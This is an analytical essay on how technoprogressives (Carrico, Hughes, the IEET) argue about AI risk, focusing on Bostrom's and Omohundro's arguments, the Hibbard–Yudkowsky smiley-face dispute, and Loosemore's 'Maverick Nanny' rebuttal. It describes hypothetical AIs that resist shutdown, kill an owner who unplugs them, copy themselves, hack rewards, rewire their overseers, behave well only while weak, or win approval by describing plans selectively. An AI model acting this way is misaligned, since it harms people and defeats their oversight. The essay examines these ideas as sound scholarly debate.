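# Technoprogressive Views of AI Risk: AI Motivation and the Burden of Proof for Doomsday Scenarios

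## What technoprogressives believe and how they came to argue about AI

Technoprogressivism is the political view that technological progress and democratic social reform depend on each other. Technoprogressives want governments to fund new technologies, regulate them for safety and make them available to everyone. The view took shape in the early 2000s on the left of transhumanism, a movement whose members think everyone should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Much of its literature concerns medicine, bodily freedom and work. Technoprogressives came to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) partly because they expected it to take away jobs, and partly because a founder of their main think tank became a leading theorist of the danger that AI could end human life.

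### Carrico's formula and Hughes's democratic transhumanism

The usual definition goes back to Dale Carrico, who in 2004 was a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley and a fellow of the newly opened Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, Carrico (2004) objected to sorting people into "transhumanists" and "luddites", arguing that knowing someone is a transhumanist does not tell you what they think about cloning, mass automation or AI research. He preferred to speak of "tech-progressive" and "bioconservative" tendencies, and he thought most people would feel both at times. He described tech-progressives as believing that technology can free people when accountable democratic authorities make sure that everyone with a stake in it gets a fair share of its costs, risks and benefits.

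Six months later, in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), Carrico made this a test of what counts as progress. A technical advance passes only if it brings a fairer distribution of costs, risks and benefits. He also argued that greater democracy and fairness, though good, cannot cope with the problems of a technological society without scientific advances to support them. He combined this view with demands for a basic income, universal health care and a democratic world federation.

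Risk is one of the things Carrico wants people to share fairly. A company that grew rich on an AI system while exposing everybody else to a small chance of disaster would fail his test even if the disaster never came. But his formula doesn't help anyone estimate that chance, and technoprogressives would later disagree about how large it is.

James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, reached a similar position through political theory. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) started from the two axes commonly used to classify political movements, economic and cultural. A person's position on one is a poor guide to their position on the other. He argued that biotechnology was adding a third axis, which he called biopolitics, with transhumanists at one end and "bio-Luddites" at the other. Most transhumanists until then had been libertarians, so defenders of the new technologies had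 paid little attention to equality. Hughes wanted to fill this gap with people who were transhumanist in biopolitics and social democratic in economics, a position he called democratic transhumanism. He later said in an interview on the IEET's site that people in this camp had adopted the term "technoprogressive", which he considered more elegant.

Both writers define themselves against bioconservatism. Bioconservatives are wary of new technology in general and firmly oppose the genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings, usually in defence of what is natural. Some have religious reasons and others environmentalist ones. Hughes replies that bioconservatives on the left confuse a technology with the power relations around it. He argues that a new technology opens new ground for both liberation and exploitation, and that democrats should organise on that ground because the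 technologies "will most likely not be stopped". The argument depends heavily on that last premise, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that governments could and should halt a particular technology, even if they share Hughes's politics.

Hughes offered six arguments against libertarian transhumanists, who would leave the use of technology to individual choice and free markets. Several concern fairness. He argued that if only the rich can buy healthier and cleverer children, the public will turn against the technology, and that automation without a guaranteed income will bring back machine-breaking. He also argued that libertarian transhumanists are inconsistent, because they want to replace chance with design yet praise the market for being natural and undesigned.

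Hughes opens, though, with an argument about catastrophe. He wrote that most transhumanists accept that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI could all cause disasters, through military or terrorist use or by reproducing out of control. Markets deal with dangers by pricing them, usually through insurance, but no insurer can cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, so he argued that only governments can provide protection on that scale. He added that this problem had led Max More, the philosopher who headed the libertarian Extropy Institute, to accept preventive action by the state. Technoprogressives therefore counted AI among catastrophic threats before their movement had settled on its name, although in 2002 Hughes did not single it out.

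Libertarians were not convinced. *Trans-Human Expressway*, Reason's review of Hughes's 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, credited his rebuttal of the left-wing Luddites but accused him of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". The worry is fair, because a frightened majority can vote to ban a treatment that a minority badly wants. But Hughes would limit majority rule with a strong liberal state that protects people's right to experiment on their own bodies and minds. In *Technoprogressive Ideology*, the IEET also calls for laws and treaties to guarantee that right. The objection has less force for AI than for medicine, because a dangerous AI would also harm people who did not choose to use it.

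Carrico soon rejected the movement that was using his word. His 2005 essay already listed strong AI, along with mind uploading and general-purpose robots, among the "idealized non-existing" devices that excite market enthusiasts. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), he mocked Hughes's democratic version of transhumanism as merely a more progressive branch of the cult. Technoprogressives have therefore never agreed even on whether advanced AI is a serious subject, since Carrico, who wrote their definition, thought it mostly a distraction.

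### Bostrom, Hughes and the IEET

Hughes founded the IEET in 2004 with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. The two had worked together in the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998, according to Edge's profile *Nick Bostrom*. In the letter *A New Focus for the IEET*, Hughes (2016) described the institute as an attempt to build a left-of-centre think tank that would work alongside the association. The founders kept the word "transhumanism" out of its name so that sympathetic academics could take part without the stigma and quarrels that came with it. The institute had an audience among the association's roughly 2,000 members. Internal surveys in those years put technoprogressives at more than 40 percent of the membership and libertarians at about 20 percent.

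The institute set up five programmes. Four dealt with longer lives, the rights of persons (human or not), popular culture, and the effects of brain technologies on moral and spiritual life. The fifth dealt with catastrophic risks, both those that technologies create and those they might help avert.

Bostrom later became known for his work on that last subject. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to its *FHI Final Report*, and directed it until it closed in April 2024. His work there popularized the idea of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the subject usually expect it to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able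 to do most of the intellectual work that people can. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might pursue some goal of its own with catastrophic results for everyone else.

So the argument between technoprogressives and people worried about AI began among colleagues. In his 2016 letter, Hughes credits Bostrom's institute with putting catastrophic risk, and AI risk in particular, on the international agenda, and he is impatient with futurists "who deny technology risks or propose magical solutions to them". Yet he also connects the IEET's campaign for a basic income with its "critique of apocalyptic and anti-political AI risk work". This wording suggests that Hughes objected to the way people worked on AI risk, without denying that the risk existed.

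His suspicion also had a political background. In the abstract of a November 2014 talk, *What is Technoprogressive Thought?*, Hughes proposed to counter the hold of "billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" on the transhumanist movement. The 2016 letter names one of the billionaires, Peter Thiel, whose donations had dominated futurist organisations and who had just backed Donald Trump for president. This helps explain why a social democrat might have been slow to warm to the arguments about AI, though it has no bearing on whether they are sound.

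### Two texts from 2014

The Technoprogressive Declaration is the closest thing technoprogressives have to a creed. It dates from the November 2014 TransVision conference in Paris, which the French Transhumanist Association, known as Technoprog, hosted on the theme of social justice. In *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, Twyman (2014) recalls that the participants worked out the text at a salon-style meeting on the Friday night. They were Amon Twyman for the Institute for Social Futurism, Hughes for the IEET, members of Technoprog, and David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists. Hughes (2014) published the *Technoprogressive Declaration* on 22 November and invited signatures. By his later count, dozens of futurist groups and hundreds of individuals endorsed it.

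The signatories call the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and say that emerging technologies could make it dramatically better or worse. Their core belief is that people need both technological progress and democracy to free themselves from their constraints. They seek allies among trade unions, the unemployed, and campaigners for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual minorities and digital freedoms. They want much more public research into ageing, universal access to any resulting therapies, and faster approval of drugs and devices. Because they expect AI and robotics to destroy more jobs than they create, they call for a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education for every human being. They also want rights for all persons, "human or not".

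In the clause on existential risk, near the end, the signatories pledge to join movements working to reduce such risks, to educate those movements about emerging threats they do not yet take seriously, and to propose ways new technologies can help. They look to international cooperation to meet both natural and man-made threats.

This commitment is real but vague. The clause names no technology, and the Declaration mentions AI only in its passage about jobs. Participants at the 2017 TransVision conference in Brussels reaffirmed the text and added ten clarifications, on matters ranging from press freedom to the value of hard work, but none was about existential risk.

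Four months before the Paris meeting, the IEET had published *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper by Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State. It attacks doomsday scenarios, in which an advanced AI destroys or subjugates humanity, often while pursuing a goal that its makers gave it. The title comes from one such scenario, about a machine that sets out to make people happy and ends by putting them all on a drip. Loosemore argues that all these scenarios are logically incoherent, because an AI that ignored its own capacity for error could never become clever enough to be a threat. He wanted AI researchers to repudiate the scenarios in public.

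The IEET did not necessarily contradict itself within a single year, since a person could sign the Declaration, worry about engineered viruses and nuclear war, and still agree with Loosemore that a runaway AI is not among the dangers. Publishing his conclusion also did not mean that the institute adopted it. Hughes wrote in 2016 that the IEET had been "inclusive and additive" and had expected little of the people whose work it promoted. Loosemore's argument is about how reasoning machines would have to work and does not depend on technoprogressive values, so a libertarian or a bioconservative could accept every step of it.

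The two texts do differ on how much alarm is warranted. The drafters in Paris thought that people were taking some emerging threats too lightly, while Loosemore thought that the public was taking one of those threats far too seriously and that this was harming AI research.

Other people close to the movement do not fully agree with either text. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and long-standing advocate of AGI, wrote a chapter with Loosemore in 2012 arguing that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway growth in machine ability, is probable, so neither man's optimism depends on AI staying weak. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, the podcaster Liron Shapira says that the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, funded some of Goertzel's early work. The institute's best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Goertzel strongly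 disagrees. He thinks AGI is more likely to turn out well if people develop it in an open and decentralised way than if a few companies, governments or armies control it.

Wood, who helped draft the Declaration and now sits on the IEET's board, takes the danger of extinction seriously. When his London Futurists and the IEET held a joint conference in September 2026, the organisers asked in *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* how a technoprogressive coalition could counter worldviews "more likely to leave humanity diminished, fragmented, or even extinct". In the published version of his conference address, *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (2026), Hughes lists "AI existential risks" among current threats, alongside the far right, the climate crisis and the wealth of oligarchs. He then says the central political question is how to assert democratic control, and his agenda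 includes making AGI a public utility.

Hughes also tests his views against those of Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston who is not a technoprogressive. They record a series of conversations called *Prosthetic Gods*, in which Eisikovits plays the sceptic. In its May Day newsletter (2026), the IEET announced that a live session of the series would cover AI and existential risks.

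Technoprogressives largely agree about who should benefit from AI and who should govern it, but they cannot work out from their values alone how likely an advanced AI is to turn on its makers, or what to do while nobody knows. The second question concerns the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence, together with a rule for what to believe or do if nobody supplies it. In medicine, technoprogressives have a fairly settled answer. Hughes wrote in 2002 that the makers of a human enhancement must prove it safe before anyone uses it, but that regulators should not hold it "hostage to vague Luddite anxieties". Both sides of the AI debate can use this standard. People who hold the risk-focused position, the view that advanced AI is likely enough to cause catastrophe that preventing this should come before building it, can cite the requirement to prove safety. Loosemore could cite the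 warning about vague anxieties, provided he is right that the fears about AI are vague.

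## The argument that advanced AI would have dangerous goals

The writers whom Loosemore criticised argue that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. They also think it is hard to specify a goal that stays harmless when something very powerful pursues it. In their view, a machine could cause harm without hating anyone, and one of their favourite examples is a robot built only to play chess.

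### Expected utility

The argument takes its picture of a decision-maker from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since a plan can turn out in several ways, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability that the plan leads to it, and adds up the products:

E[U] = Σ P(outcome given plan) × U(outcome)

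The total is the plan's expected utility, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total. For example, a robot's utility might be the number of games of chess it will play from now on. If it lets its owner unplug it tonight, it will play none, so that plan scores 0. If locking the owner out gives it a one-in-ten chance of playing another 1,000 games, that plan scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the robot locks the owner out.

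It isn't obvious that a real AI would choose in this way. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) appealed to a theorem from economics, which holds that an agent either behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility or can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they find, but an AI able to rewrite its own software could look for all of its inconsistencies. So Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to come close to maximizing expected utility, whether its makers started with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

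Bostrom (2012) is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will*, noting that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having incoherent beliefs and may save itself effort. The theorem shows that incoherent beliefs can lead to losses, but not that every AI would find them worth correcting. This matters because critics such as Loosemore say the fears apply to only one kind of AI design.

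### Almost any goal, but similar intermediate aims

Bostrom gave the argument its two best-known premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A highly intelligent machine in this sense could use all of its skill to calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

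Many people feel that a really intelligent being would see that this is pointless. Bostrom can cite David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the ability to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that we need to know what excellent planners will do, whether or not we would call them rational. The reply works, but partly because Bostrom has defined intelligence to exclude wisdom.

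The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it can sound. It concerns which minds are possible, and people will build only a few of those. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He also allows that designers might succeed in installing the goal they want, or that an AI copied from a human brain might keep human motives. The thesis becomes alarming when combined with a further claim, that a machine devoted to calculating pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis but reject this claim about engineering.

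His second premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims. An agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it still exists, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to keep its present goals, because it would stop working toward them if they changed. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with nearly any goal. Even an AI with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips and, after making them, acquires resources forever so that it can keep checking that there are 32. It would do this only if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to keep checking.

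Bostrom credits the idea to Omohundro, whose paper for the first AGI conference has probably drawn more scorn from critics than any other text on the subject. Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess robot will be dangerous unless people design it very carefully. "Without special precautions", it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources regardless of the danger to others. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues further that a robot whose owner keeps trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the owner, since nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder.

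Critics often overlook those three opening words. Loosemore quotes the sentence in full but then wrongly attributes to Omohundro the belief that every AI will turn into a psychopath however well people design it. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro defines his "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he meant the paper as a warning to engineers. Omohundro (2016) later wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had seen no evidence that aligning an AI's goals with human values is extremely hard, though he thought simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

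Defenders of the convergence thesis list several exceptions to it. An AI might change its own goals to become a partner others can trust in a bargain. The case for unlimited expansion is strongest for an AI with no serious rivals and very cheap technology. Bostrom admits that among rivals of similar strength, the reasoning becomes complicated in ways nobody fully understands. He also accepts that people might arrange things so that an AI best achieves its own goal by treating them well. But if an AI whose goal is to calculate pi came to expect more decimals from a world without people, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

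### The dopamine drip and the smiling faces

Technoprogressive critics most like to attack scenarios about machines that were meant to benefit people. In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly suggested that a superintelligence told to maximize happiness might rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars, because that would be easier than building a world to suit people as they are.

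The smiling-faces scenario came out of a long quarrel between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard's politics were close to the technoprogressives'. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his annotated list of his own writings, recommends Hughes's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* and calls for collective, democratic control of AI.

In the column that started the quarrel, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would always be ambiguous, and he did not want a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that human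 happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard expected voters to support laws requiring this, as they support safety rules for cars. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail in any case. In a 2003 exchange preserved in *Re: SIAI's Flawed Friendliness Analysis*, he wrote that a happiness drug would satisfy the machine's standard, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He thought the plan would seem to work until the machine was strong enough to replace people and expected to win if they fought back. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind models the world and considers the long term, so it would learn that human happiness involves family, freedom, friends and useful work. He said that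 he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

A numerical example illustrates Yudkowsky's point. Suppose that an AI's utility function counts the smiles it detects, and that helping people is certain to produce 8 billion smiles. The AI could instead try to turn a great deal of matter into tiny smiling images, which has a 1 percent chance of producing 10²⁰ of them and otherwise produces nothing.

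| Plan | Chance of success | Smiles if it succeeds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people | 1 | 8 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Make tiny images | 0.01 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

Making images scores 125 million times higher than helping people, and it would keep scoring higher until its chance of success fell below about 8 in 100 billion. While the AI is weak, that chance might be only one in a trillion. Making images would then score 10⁸, less than the 8 billion for helping people, so the AI would help people. Its utility function would be the same in both cases, but testers who watched only the weak AI would have no reason for alarm.

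The result depends on counting smiles without limit. If the designers gave no credit beyond the first 8 billion, the images would score only 0.01 × 8 × 10⁹, or 80 million, and helping people would score far higher. But even with this cap, the AI would go back to making images once it was more confident of making 8 billion of them than of pleasing 8 billion people.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of a technical failure that would result in a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of contradicting himself, arguing that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human being. Loosemore later based his own charge of incoherence on this reply.

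Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell them apart, but replied, in an answer quoted in *Re: Two Draft Papers* (2006), that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as their owner would wish. In *Magical Categories*, he argued further that any set of labelled pictures is consistent with an enormous number of rules for labelling new ones. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. He illustrated the problem with a story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize cloudy weather.

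Hibbard replied that people mostly agree about what is human and what isn't, and that a superintelligence could learn to agree with them if its makers rewarded agreement. By then he had given up hard-wiring and wanted the AI to keep learning. This is his best answer to the smiley faces, but the same problem arises with the reward for agreement. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". An AI that correctly classed the loudspeakers as fakes would still need a reason to care about the difference. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard's mistake was to believe in a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent that reads its own code and declines to follow the bad parts.

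A machine with a perfect grasp of smiles could also go wrong. In Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, such an AI wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. Hibbard eventually accepted a milder form of the objection, conceding in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that his AI would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that it would have made smiley faces, but said that the question was now moot. Three months later he became a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute. The scenario he conceded is close to the dopamine drip, and it does not depend on the AI misunderstanding anything, because the AI could know exactly what satisfies people and still find it easier to change them.

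### From written goals to trained ones

For years the risk-focused side mostly pictured a future machine with a definite utility function. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm write that they have in mind an AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. They set aside the reinforcement learners of the time, which learned by trial and error to collect rewards, partly because such a system might seize control of its own reward.

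Developers have since built their most capable systems without writing any such function. They train a neural network, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, first at predicting human text and then at tasks and conversation. They don't write in a goal, and they can't simply read off what goals, if any, the finished system has. Yudkowsky's point about labelled pictures applies here too, because many different sets of motives could produce the same good behaviour in training. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing to drawing from a barrel. You can learn little about one barrel by drawing from another unless the two are alike, and an AI that has become cleverer than its testers may be very different from the one they tested.

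Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put this version at the centre of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary of their view, training gives an AI a mix of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high scores, and these drives lead to catastrophe when the AI is much more powerful or meets situations unlike its training. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but gave people appetites and affections rather than a wish to spread their genes.

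Carlsmith, who wrote his review shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, doubts that the comparison with evolution is close. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it. An AI trained on human writing learns early on what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, which makes these ideas more likely to shape its motives. He also points out that image classifiers work well enough even though they make mistakes no person would make. This is less reassuring than it might seem, because an AI that searches for the plan that scores highest by its standards will tend to find the cases in which those standards are wrong, as the smile-counter did.

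He mainly disagrees about what an AI must care about for its strange drives to be fatal. He grants that a powerful AI with slightly wrong long-term aims would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that such an AI could be safe even if it were quite odd in other ways. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from machines smarter than people.

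Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. He worries that developers reward models for scoring well, which is not quite the same as helping people, and that models are learning to score well in ways the designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles Hibbard's problem, except that the AI pursues high scores instead of smiles.

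### Which premises each version needs

Every version of the argument assumes orthogonality, but only in the weak sense that great intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Every version also assumes that the AI becomes able to overcome human resistance, and that people fail to find and correct the fault in its goals in time.

The older version of the argument, in which the AI's makers write its goal, assumes that the AI maximizes a utility function or behaves much as if it did. It also assumes that the function leaves out something people care about and rewards the AI for going to extremes. Finally, it assumes that the AI keeps acting on the function after learning that its makers meant something else. Hibbard and Loosemore argue that this last premise involves a contradiction.

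Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires training to produce drives that differ from the intended ones in ways that matter in situations training did not cover. It does not require a written utility function. Some of the drives must also concern the long term, or the AI would gain little by taking power. Carlsmith asks how content the AI would be with the best option that involves no rebellion, how averse it is to the methods rebellion would require, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants power. An AI with strange drives and a firm aversion to deceiving people might never try to take power.

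Christiano worries that even a model with an ordinary drive, such as a drive to get high scores, could seek control of the people and computers that produce those scores. But taking over is far more extreme than cheating on a single task, and the model's drive would have to extend to scores well beyond its current task. If Loosemore could show that no competent engineer would build a mind around one explicit utility function, he would have answered much of what Omohundro and the early Yudkowsky argued, but he would not have answered Christiano's worry.

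## Loosemore's argument that a doomsday AI would contradict itself

Richard Loosemore turned Hibbard's objection to the smiley-face scenario into a general argument. He claims that if an AI went ahead with a disastrous plan after its makers had told it the plan was a mistake, it would be acting against what it knew about itself, and that no such machine could become superintelligent. If he is right, the dopamine drip scenario is incoherent, and nobody needs to estimate how likely it is.

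Loosemore presented the argument in a paper titled *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* at an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence symposium at Stanford in March 2014. The IEET published a longer and blunter version that July.

### A superintelligence too stupid to be dangerous

He had made a shorter version of this argument in a 2012 essay for the IEET, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*. A machine that couldn't tell maximizing human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip, he wrote, would also fail to understand most other subtle things about the world. It might not know that sending a million amps through its own circuits would destroy them, or which end of a weapon to point at its enemy. He argued that such a machine would never have become powerful.

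It seems easy to reply that a machine could understand the difference perfectly and choose the drip anyway. Loosemore later said that critics had misread him, and that he had never meant that an AI too dim to understand an instruction must be too dim to be dangerous. He was objecting to the peculiar mixture of abilities that the AI has in these stories. It believes it is making people happy while everyone on the planet is telling it to stop, yet it is brilliant at everything else, including outwitting those people when they try to unplug it. He saw no reason to expect a machine that failed so badly in one area to do so well in all the others.

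### The argument step by step

The 2014 paper is an attempt to explain why it couldn't. Its argument has six steps:

1. People who write doomsday scenarios assume that the AI will be a Canonical Logical AI.
2. They also assume that this AI will treat its conclusions as final, even when it has strong evidence that its reasoning went wrong.
3. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
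4. The AI would therefore know that it was fallible while obeying a built-in rule that it was not, which is a contradiction.
5. A machine with this contradiction at its core would either reason too badly to become superintelligent, or notice the fault and redesign itself to remove it.
6. Either way, it would never carry out the plan in the scenario.

A Canonical Logical AI, as Loosemore defines it, reasons with symbols that stand for things in the world. It might combine a symbol for Anna with one for smiling to form the proposition that Anna is smiling, and assign that proposition a degree of truth or a probability. It then uses logical rules to derive new propositions from those it accepts. An engineer can say what each symbol refers to, and no symbol has inner workings that could make a combination of symbols behave unpredictably. The machine can use a neural network for vision, but its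 core has to be logical.

The AI also needs a system to manage its motives. Its makers write its goals as propositions, like everything else it knows, and give it a mechanism that breaks each goal into smaller ones. The AI then chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. Loosemore traces this kind of design to the goal-planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the early 1960s.

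Loosemore calls the assumption in step 2 the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that follows it cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, even when faced with evidence that its conclusion is unsound. It may attach a probability to a conclusion, but once it has settled on a plan, no further context will make it reconsider. Loosemore points out that engineers routinely build sanity checks into their systems, whereas he says the doomsday writers assume that a future AI would treat its conclusions as beyond question.

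Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would have many reasons to doubt itself. Many of its concepts would have blurred edges, so that even a very clever machine might be unsure whether something was an "infelicity", to use Loosemore's example. New information could overturn what it had taken for knowledge, and its probabilities could be wrong in many ways. Its designers might still be revising its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects on long chains of thought. Because its time is limited, it would often have to cut a search short, and might have reached a different conclusion had it continued a moment longer. Loosemore therefore asks how a machine could be superintelligent and also "able to ignore a gigantic inconsistency in its reasoning".

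Loosemore offers two pieces of evidence that people believe in the doctrine. First, he imagines the programmers telling the AI that its reasoning sometimes fails, that a design error which makes it defy their intentions is a perfect example, and that the dopamine plan is plainly such an error. He says the scenario can continue only if the AI answers that it doesn't care. Second, he cites the "Golem Genie" from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. This immensely powerful being follows instructions precisely and recognizes only exact specifications of rules and values. Loosemore takes this literalness to be the same doctrine.

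Loosemore thinks the contradiction would ruin the machine because logical systems handle contradictions badly. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a machine accepts both "my conclusions are always right" and "my conclusions are sometimes wrong". From the first, it can infer that either its conclusions are always right or the moon is made of cheese. Since it also accepts that its conclusions are sometimes wrong, it can then infer that the moon is made of cheese. Loosemore is right that a machine which reasoned like this would not conquer anything, though logicians have devised systems in which a contradiction does not prove everything.

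Loosemore expects that if the machine survived long enough to examine its own design, it would ask for repairs. It would tell its engineers that its reasoning was unstable and recommend a design that took far more context into account. The code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions would then have final control over those plans. The machine would ask for these changes to avoid instability, even if it had no concern for human welfare. He concludes that even the worst-designed Canonical Logical AI would never become a menace, though he doubts that anyone could get such a design to work at all.

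### Checking code, efficiency and the AI's childhood

Loosemore answers Yudkowsky's charge that his critics believe in a ghost in the machine by saying that no ghost is needed, because programmers could write what he calls checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in his 2011 paper and called it "an extremely good idea". But he warned that an AI trying to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do better by rewiring their brains than by improving the code.

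Loosemore finds this absurd. If the AI has to consult the programmers before it acts, it has to ask them before it does the rewiring, and they will say no.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore have different software in mind. Yudkowsky's AI maximizes a quantity, so if better code would bring the programmers' satisfaction to 0.8 and rewiring the programmers would bring it to 1, the AI rewires them. Loosemore's AI may act on a plan only if the plan meets a certain condition, and a plan to rewire the programmers wouldn't meet it. But this safeguard depends heavily on how the AI asks for approval, since it may be able to get approval by describing its plan selectively.

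When Loosemore posted his paper on the online forum LessWrong in 2015, one commenter argued that most of the difficulty lies in translating the AI's plans into ideas that people understand, because its concepts might not match theirs. Loosemore suggested that the AI could first ask whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them, and consult a sample of people about anything forceful. The commenter replied that a machine's concept of force might match ours in a great many examples but differ in an important case, such as manipulation by words alone. Loosemore thought that the kind of AI he favours, in which very many weak constraints act together to determine thought and motivation, would automatically group manipulation with force because it would connect deception with harm. This may be true, but it was a prediction about a kind of AI that nobody had built.

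He also accuses Yudkowsky of rigging the example. In Loosemore's retelling, the AI is allowed to override its checking code for the sake of efficiency, but not to override its goal when the programmers tell it there has been a mistake. He says designers don't have to put efficiency first, and that the whole scenario would disappear if they ranked it lower.

An AI that maximizes utility, however, can favor efficiency even if no line of its code mentions it. The smile-counting AI prefers tiny images because they have a higher expected score. To get a different result, the designers would have to change what the AI counts or rule out certain plans regardless of score, for instance by letting it compare only plans the programmers have approved. Loosemore is right that designers are free to do this. He calls the change trivial, but it would be trivial only if they could define approval without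 leaving loopholes.

Loosemore's remark about the AI's childhood is more persuasive. He argues that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence against the dopamine plan has probably ignored such evidence before. It would have "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and so never learned enough to be a threat. In the 2015 discussion, he suggested that such a machine might carry the baby out to the compost heap when it meant to answer a move in postal chess, or start cooking eggs by making an attachment for a table saw.

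Engineers would certainly notice a machine like that. Mistakes about facts and plans also hinder an AI whatever its goal, so there is good reason to think that a highly capable one would have eliminated most of them. But the smile-counting AI needn't make any such mistakes. It helps people while it is weak, so its behavior early in development would look exemplary.

Loosemore expects opponents to accuse him of anthropomorphism, of assuming that a machine must think as people do or share human values. He denies both assumptions, and says his argument requires only that the machine be consistent with what it knows, whatever its values are. He also objects to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence because it counts a relentless optimizer as intelligent even if the optimizer contradicts itself. He thinks a definition should start with what seven billion people already do.

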